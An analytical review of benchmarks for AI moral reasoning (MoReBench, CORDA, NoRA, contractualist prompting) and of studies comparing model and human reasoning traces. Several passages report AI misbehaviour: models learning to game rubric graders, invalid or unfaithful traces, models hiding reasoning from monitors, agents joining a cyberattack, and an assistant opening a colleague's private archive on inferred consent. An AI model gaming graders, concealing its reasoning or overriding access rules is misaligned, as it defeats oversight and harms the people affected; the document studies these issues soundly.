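Many people now ask language models for moral advice, and developers let AI agents make decisions that affect others. Researchers have begun to score how well these systems reason about moral questions, using standards taken from opinion surveys, philosophical theories, experts' criteria and imagined bargains. A system can score well on one of these standards and badly on another.

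### Predicting a judgement and deriving one

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, separate two tasks that researchers often confuse. In the *value problem*, a system has to predict what people would judge. If q is a moral question, π is a population and j is a judgement, the system has to estimate

P(j | q, π)

which is the share of that population who would give each judgement. If 70% of the adults in Ruth's town think she may take her father's car keys, a system that answers "70%" has solved the value problem for that question.

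In the *norm problem*, the system gets a question and a moral theory, and has to produce a judgement and a justification that validly derives it from the theory's principles and the morally relevant features of the case. Given utilitarianism and Ruth's question, the system would have to identify the risk of a crash and what her father would lose, add up the effects on everyone, and give the answer that the total supports.

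A system could learn the 70% figure from surveys without being able to derive anything. It could also correctly derive a utilitarian answer that most of the town rejects.

Kierans and colleagues illustrate the difference with care and harm. Psychologists often measure values with questionnaires based on Moral Foundations Theory, which lists concerns that shape people's moral intuitions, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Suppose a system scores high on care, and someone asks it about the surgeon who could save several patients by killing a healthy person. A utilitarian who cares about harm adds up the harms, and may approve. A Kantian who cares just as much forbids the killing, because the surgeon would be using a person as a mere means. A virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate surgeon would do. All three could give the same answers to the questionnaire, so we can't tell from the care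 score what verdict the system will reach, or whether it can derive one.

A benchmark of moral reasoning can have a problem with *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a benchmark by Junfeng Jiao and colleagues, who define moral reasoning as including the application of principles but base their scores on Moral Foundations Theory.

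Scoring a model by its accuracy can create a similar problem. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) tested 12 open models on four datasets of moral questions with labelled answers. The models were more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, and more accurate still with certain prompts that gave the reasoning a moral structure. One of the best prompts combined a standard list of human values with care ethics, which emphasises empathy and duties within relationships. This prompt may have improved the models' reasoning, but it may also have raised their accuracy because the people who labelled the answers shared its values.

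The norm problem also has limits as a standard for good reasoning. Someone has to supply the moral theory, and a system that reasoned validly from a sexist principle would still solve the problem. Some theories, such as Scanlon's, leave so much to judgement that two careful people can derive different answers from the same facts.

*Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 review by Aaron Snoswell, Daniel Kilov and Seth Lazar, reports that few researchers have thoroughly tested the moral reasoning of AI systems. According to Kierans and colleagues' summary of the review, some researchers assess the justifications that models give, but they usually rely on surface checks, such as consistency, or on subjective ratings. They don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision. The review recommends breaking moral reasoning into steps and judging it by expert standards.

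### A rubric for a mountain rescue

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt of this kind described here. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote a *rubric* for each of 1,000 dilemmas. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring a piece of reasoning. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total, with 20 to 49 per dilemma and weights from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert reviewed each rubric. In 59% of the dilemmas the model advises a person, and in the rest it must act itself.

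In one dilemma, the leader of a research expedition in the Himalayas has to decide whether to continue to the summit. Alex, the team's most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness, and a rescue would be nearly impossible. If the team turns back, it loses data that could help treat people who lack oxygen. The experts sorted their criteria into five dimensions:

| Dimension | Share of all criteria | Example from the mountain rubric | Average share satisfied in models' reasoning |
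|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | 39% | Recognises that several moral issues are involved | 53% |
| Logical process | 24% | Considers that if the strongest climber is ill, others may be in danger | 48% |
| Helpful outcome | 16% | States a clear conclusion | 50% |
| Clear process | 13% | States that the implications of each option must be considered | 54% |
| Harmless outcome | 8% | Doesn't recommend leaving Alex behind | 81% |

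The score is the share of the total weight that a response satisfies. A response satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault it describes. If p is a criterion's weight, and r is 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, then:

Score = 100 × (sum of r × |p|) ÷ (sum of |p|)

The published formula sets r to −1 instead of 0 for an unsatisfied criterion. The worst possible score would then be −100, but Chiu and colleagues say it is 0, and their results fit the version above. For example, GPT-5 satisfied between 52% and 85% of the criteria in each dimension and scored 61, whereas the published formula would have given it about 23.

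The mountain rubric has 18 positive criteria worth 45 points and two negative ones worth 3 points each, so the maximum is 51. Suppose one response lists every consideration in the rubric but recommends nothing. It loses 8 points for the three criteria about the conclusion, and a strict grader would also withhold the 3 points for weighing two values against each other. It still gets 40 points, or 78%. Another response briefly argues that the data isn't worth a man's life where nobody could rescue him, and that the team should turn back. It might get 23 points, or 45%, even though only this response helps the leader decide.

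Kierans and colleagues raise this objection in general terms, saying that models can get credit for listing considerations without integrating them. The mountain rubric supports their objection, because its few criteria about how the conclusion follows from the reasoning are worth much less than those for listing considerations.

Chiu and colleagues checked whether their rubrics can distinguish good reasoning from bad. Experts wrote arguments of about 500 words at three levels of quality for 30 of the dilemmas, and the scores differed significantly between levels. But the instructions for low-quality arguments described reasoning that ignores important considerations and the perspectives of many affected people, so counting the considerations would probably have separated the levels too. A harder test would use an essay that mentions every important consideration but draws a conclusion that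 doesn't follow from them.

The experts' *best* arguments averaged only 53. The final answers of all 14 models that Chiu and colleagues tested scored higher. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63 with answers of about 2,100 characters, while the experts' 500 words would come to roughly 3,000. The 30 dilemmas may have been unusually hard. If not, either these models already argued better than experts in moral philosophy, or the rubrics reward coverage more than argument. The rubrics are probably at least part of the explanation.

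### Opposite conclusions and similar experts

A fair rubric should give similar scores to good arguments for opposite conclusions. To test this, a second group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion to the first group's in each of the 30 dilemmas. The two groups' arguments averaged 53 and 55, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.56).

The similarity of the two averages is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because the researchers assigned the first group's conclusions at random. If every rubric strongly favoured one side, the first group would be on the favoured side in about half of the dilemmas and the second group in the other half, so the averages would still be about the same. To detect this bias, researchers would have to measure the gap between the groups within each dilemma.

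The rubrics may have gaps, because the instructions allowed experts to require a definite answer in certain cases, mostly those where the AI system acts for itself. The instructions also told reviewers to consider whether such a rubric had missed arguments for the other side. This probably helps, but it depends on the reviewer thinking of those arguments.

Reviewers also can't easily notice assumptions they share with the writers. About 83% of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 74% were men. Chiu and colleagues asked them to be as neutral as possible between moral theories and to remove claims that many moral philosophers would reject. But even views that philosophers agree on may be particular to their culture. The mountain rubric, for instance, deducts 3 points for saying that one option is universally correct. Someone from a tradition with strict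 duties might believe that a leader must never risk a companion's life for data, and would lose points for saying so. Kohlberg's critics made a similar complaint when villagers scored lower than university-educated people on his stages.

### Who decides whether a response meets a criterion

Grading every response by hand would take far too long, so Chiu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-oss-120b, judge whether each response met each criterion. They compared its answers with an expert's on 7,176 decisions. The model scored 77 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal importance to "met" and "not met". Guessing would score about 50, and a second expert scored 75 against the first. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than GPT-oss-120b, but cost about 80 times as much.

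The automatic grader therefore seems to be about as good as another expert, but it is less clear how reliable the experts are. Chiu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.75 between the experts and call this excellent. But if both experts say "met" equally often, a macro-F1 of 75 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.50. If the macro-F1 is right, experts often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, even though the criteria were supposed to be objective. This disagreement matters more for a model's score on a single dilemma than for its average over hundreds.

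### What models scored in 2025

Chiu and colleagues scored each model's *thinking trace*, the text it produces before answering, separately from its final answer. They also calculated a length-corrected score, because longer responses have more chances to meet criteria:

Corrected score = score × 1,000 ÷ average length in characters

These are the results for six of the 14 models, all from 2025, and the average for all 14:

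| Model | Thinking trace | Average trace length | Corrected trace score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 70 | 3,691 | 19 | 75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 70 | 3,164 | 22 | 78 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65 | 2,228 | 29 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 3,895 | 16 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 1,272 | 40 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 2,705 | 13 | 74 |
| *Average of 14* | 55 | 2,786 | 23 | 72 |

The companies behind closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini often publish only a summary of a model's reasoning trace, which makes trace scores hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest trace score but gave some of the better final answers, so its summaries may have left out most of its reasoning. Even a full trace might not reflect the process that produced the answer.

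Larger models didn't reliably do better than smaller ones from the same company. Trace scores also had little or no correlation (between −0.25 and 0.22) with results on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Chiu and colleagues conclude that such tests can't predict how well a model reasons about moral questions. That may be right, but they could easily have missed a moderate correlation because they had only 14 models to compare.

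Models did best at avoiding harmful advice. This is partly an easy target, since both harmlessness criteria in the mountain rubric describe things to avoid, so an empty response would satisfy them. Models did worst at the logical process, which includes explaining how the considerations relate to each other. This second result seems more important, because people who ask for advice about a hard choice can often list the considerations themselves.

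The length correction substantially changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 has the highest corrected score but a below-average uncorrected one. Chiu and colleagues defend the correction by arguing that people have limited time for moral decisions too. Kierans and colleagues object that it rewards minimal responses that hide the reasoning.

The arithmetic supports the objection. Negative criteria make up about 10% of the benchmark's total weight, so a model that said nothing relevant would score about 10. If its responses averaged 100 characters, its corrected score would be about 98, more than twice the highest corrected score of any real model. Resource rationality allows for long thought when the stakes are high, but if scores are divided by length, a response twice as long needs twice the score to get the same corrected score, whatever the stakes. It would be better to give every model the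 same length limit.

A smaller set of 150 dilemmas tests the norm problem more directly. For each dilemma, the model gets a definition of one of five moral theories, and the rubric covers reasoning within that theory. Average trace scores were 66 for Kantian ethics, 65 for utilitarianism, 63 for Scanlon's contractualism, 58 for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57 for David Gauthier's contractarianism, in which self-interested people bargain over rules. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models favour the first two because academic writing discusses those theories more, or because of how companies train the models. But each theory had its own 30 dilemmas and its own rubrics, so some sets may just have been harder.

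### Following someone else's priorities

Other researchers look at which principles a model uses or follows. According to Kierans and colleagues, Benedict Brady and Matt Mandel's PhilosophyBench (2026) classifies a model's reasons as consequentialist or deontological (based on duties). These labels can show which kind of reasoning a model tends to use, but a bad consequentialist argument would presumably get the same label as a good one.

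In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) instead give models a ranked list of rules and check whether the chosen action fits the ranking. They give each rule more weight than all the lower-ranked rules combined. In the simplest version with three rules, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so an action that satisfies only the top rule scores 4/7 and one that satisfies only the other two scores 3/7.

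One study tested ten small and medium-sized models on 90 dilemmas, first without a ranking of moral priorities and then with one. Without a ranking, nine of the ten behaved most like someone who puts avoiding direct personal harm above reducing total harm. With a ranking, every model still sometimes chose an action that violated it, from 14% of cases for the best model to 27% for the worst.

The failures depended on how the harm came about. When the rules said to minimise harm to people, all ten models would pull a lever that killed one person and saved five. But nine of the ten refused more than half the time to push someone to his death for the same result. Most also refused to let a surgeon kill a healthy patient for his organs.

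Singh and colleagues treat this as a lack of *moral controllability*, the ability to follow moral priorities that someone specifies, and say they aren't recommending that users be able to override safety training. The test makes sense as a measure of controllability but is doubtful as a measure of moral reasoning, because people can let the surgeon's case count against the principle, as they did in Horne, Powell and Hummel's experiment. A model that refuses to take the organs might be doing the same thing, or might only be avoiding words that its training has made it avoid, and the action it chooses doesn't show which.

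Looking at actions does have one advantage, because a grader who checks only whether a response states the right priority can give credit to one that violates it. In a dilemma about a fire, the ranking put human safety above robot safety. The model Command-R 7B decided to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots, and explained that human safety came first because the robots could help in future rescues.

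### Reasons for what to do next

The benchmarks above describe the dilemma in words, so someone has already picked out the facts that matter. *NoRA* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) instead shows models about five seconds of video, filmed from the point of view of someone doing an everyday task, such as mowing a lawn. The model must say what that person could reasonably do next. In the fullest version of the task, it must also link each action to a reason and each reason to something visible.

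Annotators made the same kind of diagram for 190 clips, with an average of seven facts, five reasons and three reasonable actions. Correct reasoning means a close match with their diagram. The score combines three parts, each from 0 to 1: how well the actions match (A), how well the facts match (F), and how well the facts and reasons support the right actions (S):

Score = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

A weakness in any one part lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. A model that scores 0.9 for actions, 0.9 for facts and 0.1 for support gets 0.43 instead of 0.63.

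In one clip, a badminton player holds out the shuttlecock to someone nearby while the players across the net wait. A small Qwen model recognised the game but missed the handover, predicting that the player would serve and giving reasons about keeping the rally going. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 12 models tested, at 0.385. Models were usually better at finding relevant facts than at finding the full range of reasonable actions.

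Li and colleagues also ran the kind of check that the MoReBench rubrics need. They took the annotators' diagrams, which set the upper limit for the score, and replaced the reasons for each action with wrong ones. The score fell only to 0.83. The part of the score for support fell further, so it does detect the change, but most of the change doesn't show in the overall score. Scored this way, Ruth would keep most of her marks even if her reason for requesting the driving assessment was the newspaper story.

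Another result raises doubts about what the scores mean. Three people watched 30 of the clips and each named one action. Their answers scored an average of 0.257 for how well they matched the annotators' actions, while the models' chosen actions scored between 0.281 and 0.386 with the simplest prompt. Li and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison, and suggest that the models' training data may cover more kinds of activity than any one person knows. It seems more likely that the three people thought of reasonable actions that the annotators hadn't listed, or described the listed actions in different words. A low score may therefore mean that a model reasoned badly or that it reasoned differently from the annotators.

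### Models that imagine a bargain

Levine, Franklin and colleagues tested whether prompts could make models reason according to resource-rational contractualism, the theory that people save effort by approximating what rational bargainers would agree to. They developed the prompts on 130 stories about a man and his neighbour's property, then wrote 240 cases in which an AI agent has to decide whether to break a rule.

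In a typical hard case, an AI assistant needs one work email to save a project that would benefit the whole team. The email is in the private archive of Chloe, a team member who can't be reached. The researchers count opening the archive as the correct answer, because Chloe would gain too and would agree if asked. In the easy cases, breaking the rule would do a lot of harm for a small benefit, so the correct answer is to obey it.

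Four models from 2025 answered under four different prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Length of response |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | Fairly high, but lower on hard cases | Very short |
| Find the obvious rules and apply them | Nearly perfect on easy cases, low on hard ones | Short |
| Imagine a negotiation that maximises mutual benefit | Nearly perfect on both | Longest |
| Choose between rules and negotiation, based on the stakes and how unusual the case is | High on both | In between |

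The last prompt helped the smallest model most. The results show that models can switch methods when told to, and save effort by doing so. They don't show that the bargaining answers are morally better. The researchers used mutual benefit to set the correct answers, and the negotiation prompt told models to maximise mutual benefit and ignore other ideas of morality. The cases also make the test easier than it sounds. The answer is "break the rule" in every hard case and "obey it" in every easy one, so a model could get full marks just by checking whether the benefits are large and the harm small.

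Many people would also dispute the answer about Chloe. The assistant infers her consent from its own expectations, which is the weakness Mullen and Bauman found in imagined negotiations between people. A company that wants its AI agents to stay out of private files would also mark the answer wrong. It might reasonably prefer an agent that follows the rule, even if some projects are lost, because it can't check every conversation the agent imagines.

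Levine, Franklin and colleagues also propose a formula for choosing a method, though they didn't use it in the experiment. The agent should pick the method with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of the method)

With this formula, the choice of method can depend on the units used. Suppose following a rule gives two people gains of $4 and $12, and bargaining gives them $5 and $10 but costs $3 more in effort. In dollars, the rule scores 48 and bargaining scores 50 − 3 = 47, so the agent should follow the rule. In cents, the rule scores 480,000 and bargaining scores 500,000 − 300 = 499,700, so the agent should bargain. The Nash solution itself doesn't depend on the units; the problem comes from subtracting a cost from the product of the gains. Levine, Franklin and colleagues present the formula as only one way to express their idea, and a version that compared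 costs with each person's gains separately might avoid the problem.

### Training a model to pass

Levine, Franklin and colleagues suggest that developers could train models on examples of contractualist reasoning, perhaps written by philosophers. Other researchers have begun to use rubrics as rewards in training, for questions whose answers nobody can check. Either approach could improve how models reason, but it could also teach them to produce text that only looks like good reasoning to the grader.

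Chiu and colleagues keep half of their dilemmas private so that models can't memorise the rubrics for that half. Models can still learn general habits that score well, such as naming every person affected and ending with a recommendation. Karvetski and colleagues' forecasters did much the same when they knew graders would judge their explanations.

In forecasting, outcomes can help show whether a model uses the considerations it lists. For moral dilemmas, researchers could instead change one fact and see whether the model's advice changes. They might tell a model advising an expedition leader that Alex, one of the climbers, has recovered and that a doctor has cleared him to climb, or that he has got worse. A model that has only learned to list considerations will add the new fact to its list, but one that uses them should sometimes change its advice. Researchers could ask experts beforehand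 which changes should affect the advice.

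## Comparing human and AI reasoning step by step

Researchers can compare a model's reasoning with recordings of people working on the same problems, rather than with a rubric. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared about 192,000 thinking traces (also called *chains of thought*) from AI models with 1,346 think-aloud records from people.

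### Twenty-eight elements

From research in cognitive science, Li, Kargupta and colleagues drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning in four groups:

| Group | Elements | Examples | What Ruth might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | 4 | Logical coherence | "If the garage explains the scrapes, they tell me little about his eyes" |
| Monitoring and control | 5 | Self-awareness, goal management, evaluation | "I don't know enough about eyesight to judge this" |
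| Ways to organise knowledge | 7 | Causal, temporal and spatial organisation | "Poor night vision could cause scrapes in a dark garage" |
| Operations | 12 | Selective attention, forward chaining, verification | "Let me check that both scrapes happened there" |

*Selective attention* means picking out the details that matter, and *forward chaining* means reasoning from known facts to a conclusion. *Verification* means checking a single step, and *evaluation* means judging whether the whole approach is working.

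Most of the traces came from 16 open text models, which worked on 10,597 problems. The comparison with people used another 30 problems, which needed no specialist knowledge and included no moral dilemmas. Ten were story problems, in which a narrative contains a calculation. Ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, for example when a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts. The other ten were case analyses, which involve several parties and are *ill-structured problems*, meaning they have unclear goals, several possible solutions and no sure way to check the answer.

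The human records came from 236 people, and 15 of the text models each solved every problem once. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then marked the stretches of text that showed each element and scored the element 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). The researchers had developed GPT-4.1's instructions on a pilot set of human records that two people scored by hand.

Longer traces contain more elements, so the researchers corrected for length:

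Corrected score = score × log 368 ÷ log (number of words)

The median length is 368 words. On the problem about the friend, one person spoke 285 words and one model wrote 744. Correcting for length changes a score of 2 to 2.09 for the person and 1.79 for the model. After this correction, 25 of the 28 elements were still more common in the models' traces. Some of that difference may come from the method, because people who think aloud often leave well-practised steps unspoken.

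### What correct reasoning has in common

GPT-4.1 also judged the answers, counting each one as correct if it was at least as good as a reference answer. For problems with no checkable answer, such as case analyses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference, so "correct" there means that GPT-4.1 judged the answer at least as good as Claude's. By GPT-4.1's judgments, people were right 38% of the time, and the models were right about 80% of the time, as inferred from the published averages.

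These are the average corrected scores for five of the elements:

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Forward chaining | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Selective attention | 1.29 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

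Twelve elements were significantly more common in correct reasoning for both people and models. The strongest included forward chaining, selective attention, breaking a problem into parts, and building complex ideas from simple ones. Because people and models otherwise reason so differently, Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that these elements reflect what any reasoner needs to solve the problems.

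The largest contrast is in coherence, which was 77% higher in people's correct records than in their incorrect ones, but only about 10% higher in the models' correct records. When a person's reasoning fails, the record often stops making sense, whereas a model's failed record reads almost as smoothly as a successful one. A supervisor who judges reasoning by how coherent it sounds will therefore catch more human errors than AI errors.

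This contrast also appears within the case analyses alone. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the association between coherence and success there was 0.48 for people and 0.04 for models. The mix of problems could still have produced some of the overall contrast. People were less coherent on case analyses than on story problems, so if they also got fewer case analyses right, their incorrect records would look less coherent for that reason alone.

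A lack of verification seems to be a more useful warning sign in models, since verification was much rarer in their incorrect traces. But that average comes from only about 90 traces, and the mix of problems may also affect it.

People also gave more signs than models did that they were struggling. Monitoring and control made up 25% of the elements in people's incorrect records and 17% in their correct ones, partly because some participants said they weren't good at this type of problem. Models' incorrect records showed less self-awareness than their correct ones.

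### When nobody can check the answer

Both groups used fewer elements on case analyses than on story problems, but they differed in what they dropped. The table shows the change in four scores from story problems to case analyses:

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluation | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |

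People kept monitoring themselves at about the same level, while models monitored themselves much less. Li, Kargupta and colleagues think this difference comes from training. Developers often reward reasoning models for answers that a program can verify, which may teach the models to recheck a sum but not a moral argument. If so, models would check themselves least on moral questions, where outside checks are also weakest.

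The evidence for this is only suggestive. Models started from a higher level of verification, averaging 0.67 across the 30 problems compared with 0.41 for people, so they may still check about as often as people do on case analyses. The self-awareness label is also loose. The researchers define it as assessing one's own knowledge and abilities, but in their published example they apply it to a participant's remark that slow replies hurt because prompt texting matters to them. The problem invited such remarks by asking people to imagine that the friend was their own.

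Researchers have also paid more attention to some elements than to others. Li, Kargupta and colleagues collected 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that 54% deliberately included verification in their design, while only 13% did so for self-awareness. The search terms influenced these percentages, so they don't describe the field as a whole.

### The order of the steps

To study the order of elements, the researchers turned each trace into a diagram. A link between two elements shows whether the text of one follows the other, lies inside it or covers nearly the same words. For each type of problem, they built two sequences of up to seven elements. The *typical* sequence starts with the element that most often comes first and keeps following the most common link. The *successful* sequence follows the links most strongly associated with correct answers.

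On diagnosis problems, models most often began with forward chaining (45% of traces), but the successful sequence began with selective attention. So models tended to start on a solution before working out which facts mattered. Careless Ruth does something similar when she starts from the newspaper story and never asks what the scrapes show.

The pattern was less clear on the case analyses that people also solved, where selective attention was among the first three elements in the models' typical sequence too. The researchers also built the successful sequences one link at a time, so perhaps no successful trace followed one from start to finish.

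### A prompt that supplies the steps

Li, Kargupta and colleagues next tested whether models would do better when given the steps to take in a prompt. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn the successful sequence of steps for each type of problem into instructions. For dilemmas, the instructions were to identify the conflicting values, think of possible resolutions, work out where each would lead, and separate the considerations that could change the choice from details that are merely emotionally striking.

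Fifteen models tried up to 50 problems of each of 11 types, with and without the instructions. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Models | All types | Well-structured problems | Ill-structured problems | Dilemmas alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five weakest | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Five in the middle | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Five strongest | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |

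The two smallest models lost 13.1 and 9.5 points overall, probably because they couldn't follow a long plan while solving a problem. The strongest models gained, which suggests that they can carry out useful steps that they don't choose on their own. All five were open models from 2025, so even the strongest are far behind today's best.

Dilemmas account for all of the extra benefit on ill-structured problems. In the strongest group, the gains were 8.4 points on case analysis and 2.0 on design. Their average, 5.2, is slightly less than the gain on well-structured problems. The interpretation of the extra benefit therefore depends on what the 18.8-point gain on dilemmas means.

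Accuracy is an odd measure for dilemmas, because the study defines a dilemma as a conflict with no solution that satisfies every side. Most of the dilemmas were disputed claims about medicine and geopolitics, rewritten as questions, and the reference answers came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same model wrote the instructions, so the instructions may have improved the reasoning or just made the answers more like Claude's. The instructions for dilemmas were also the longest, at 1,215 words compared with 344 for story problems. They call for a thorough survey of options and consequences, and a judge comparing two answers may prefer the one that covers more, much as answers with more coverage score higher under the MoReBench rubrics. To separate these explanations, researchers could give models the same steps in a different order, at the same length, and have people judge the answers without seeing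 Claude's reference answers.

The choice of problems also inflates the gain. The researchers aimed for samples in which each model had originally got half the problems wrong. But across all the dilemmas, the five strongest models had already met the standard 89% of the time, so in ordinary use the instructions could add at most 11 percentage points.

### Models that imitate students

Think-aloud studies are slow and expensive, so researchers might hope to replace some participants with language models. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested how realistic the results would be, using 630 remarks that ten university students made while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They gave GPT-4.1 each student's previous remark and told it to act as a novice and produce the next one. In another version, the model also received the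 problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

The model's remarks were long, fluent and too competent. When one student said only "Two atoms", the model continued with a complete worked solution. Its remarks had an average similarity of 0.16 to what the students really said next, or 0.19 when it had the extra information, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning and values near 0 mean unrelated. These low scores are hard to interpret alone, because two students at the same step might also say different things. But the model's remarks also followed on from the previous remark much more closely than the students' did, and the extra information widened this gap.

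The model also predicted poorly whether a student would get the next step right. Students succeeded on about 36% of steps, but the model's average prediction was 69%, or 83% when it had more information. When a step that a student got right was compared with one that a student got wrong, the model gave the right one the higher probability only 53% of the time, or 57% with more information, compared with 50% for guessing.

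Borchers and colleagues deliberately kept their prompt short, and one that described how novices go wrong might have worked better. Still, the result fits the finding about coherence. In human records, hesitation and confusion are often the best evidence that someone is struggling, and simulated students tend to leave them out.

### Time and tokens

Other researchers have compared the amount of reasoning people and models do, but not its content. In a 2025 study, Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. They timed the people and counted the *tokens* (words or parts of words) that each model produced before its answer.

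Problems that took people longer also took models more tokens, and the same was true of whole types of problem. Arithmetic took both the least effort, and puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids took the most. An earlier version of the paper, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, reported this for four types of problem. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extends the comparison to choosing between possible explanations. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) extends it to dilemmas about moderating online content, which are closer to moral questions.

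It isn't clear what the match shows. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that a correlation doesn't show a common cause. For example, a child who works out 17 × 45 by counting beans and an accountant who does it in columns both take longer than they would over 2 × 3, but they follow different steps. De Varda has replied that the match still needs explaining, and that a trace can track human effort without accurately describing the model's reasoning.

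*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that a model's effort setting, which controls how much it may think, doesn't change how closely its token counts match the time humans take. Judging by the title, this may be because the setting limits how long a model can think without determining how long it thinks about each problem. The paper also warns that token counts are a crude measure of computation. Thinking time is therefore a useful sign of a problem's difficulty, but a poor guide to how the model got its answer.

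### Does the text show the reasoning?

All the comparisons of steps depend on traces being at least roughly *faithful*, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. Safety researchers rely on this too. In 2026, for example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, read the traces of a large group of agents to find out why they had taken part in a cyberattack.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied the simpler question of whether the trace validly derives the answer. They trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems. In one problem, each salt marsh has a given number of manatees, each manatee has a given number of each organ, and the question is how many organs a salt marsh has. Because a program generated the problems, another program could check whether each step of a trace used the right quantities.

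All the training examples had valid traces and needed at most 15 operations. The models then faced harder problems:

| Operations needed | Answers correct | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

Traces became less trustworthy as the problems became less familiar, although training had not rewarded the models for hiding anything. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations contained no faulty arithmetic or grammar, so a reader would have to compare the trace with the original problem to find the mistake.

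An invalid trace can still be faithful. Suppose Ruth reads the wrong line of a bus timetable, but both buses leave at 9:15. She gets the right time from a wrong step, and her account of that step is accurate. Something similar can happen here, because every quantity is a whole number from 0 to 22, so a wrong one may match the right one by chance. Puduppully and colleagues say they didn't measure faithfulness.

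Their other experiments show that a trace can help a model without making sense to a reader. They scrambled the words in the first 30% of sentences in each training trace. Models trained on these traces never produced a valid trace, but answered 75% of the 15-operation problems correctly, compared with 25% for models trained to give only the answer. They also trained models on traces that belonged to different problems. These models got 82% right on the kind of problem they had trained on, while models that wrote no trace got 88%, so the mismatched traces seem to have been useless.

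Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on such problems wrote the shortest possible solutions, and took this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces that calculated every quantity, needed or not. Only 40% of these models' traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original models. The absence of unnecessary steps may therefore reflect the training examples, and the same could be true of the coherence that Li, Kargupta and colleagues found in failed traces.

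These models were tiny by current standards, so the percentages don't carry over to large ones. But Puduppully and colleagues also cite studies in which larger models gave plausible explanations that left out something that influenced the answer. People do this too, like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness one element at a time. For example, a researcher could change the result of a verification step in the trace and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that check.

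In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a report from December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other methods of oversight can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Unwritten reasoning also limits comparisons with people, because a model that can solve a case analysis without writing anything down may have checked its work even if its trace shows little verification.

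### Should AI reason as people do?

People may see a difference between a system's reasoning and their own as a fault. Keswani and colleagues want developers to be able to build systems that reason as their users do. They argue that people find familiar reasoning easier to follow, so they can better predict where it will fail. They add that someone who hands a decision to a system may want it to act for the right reasons, especially on moral questions.

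Their most concrete argument is that a system can make the same choices as people without reasoning the same way. Many methods for learning from human choices assume that people add up weighted factors, but in interviews people often describe thresholds. Ruth might believe that anyone who fails an eye test must stop driving, however inconvenient that is. A system that adds up weighted factors could agree with her about most drivers and still let one with very poor eyesight keep driving because he lives forty miles from a shop.

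Keswani and colleagues also surveyed 150 Americans about three imaginary systems, which they described as equally accurate. The first couldn't explain its decisions. The second explained them accurately but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign. The third explained them accurately and reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". Most participants preferred the third system in five of 16 areas, including advice on moral dilemmas, bail decisions and the choice of military targets. People leaned towards the second system for fraud detection and software faults, and towards the first for weather forecasts.

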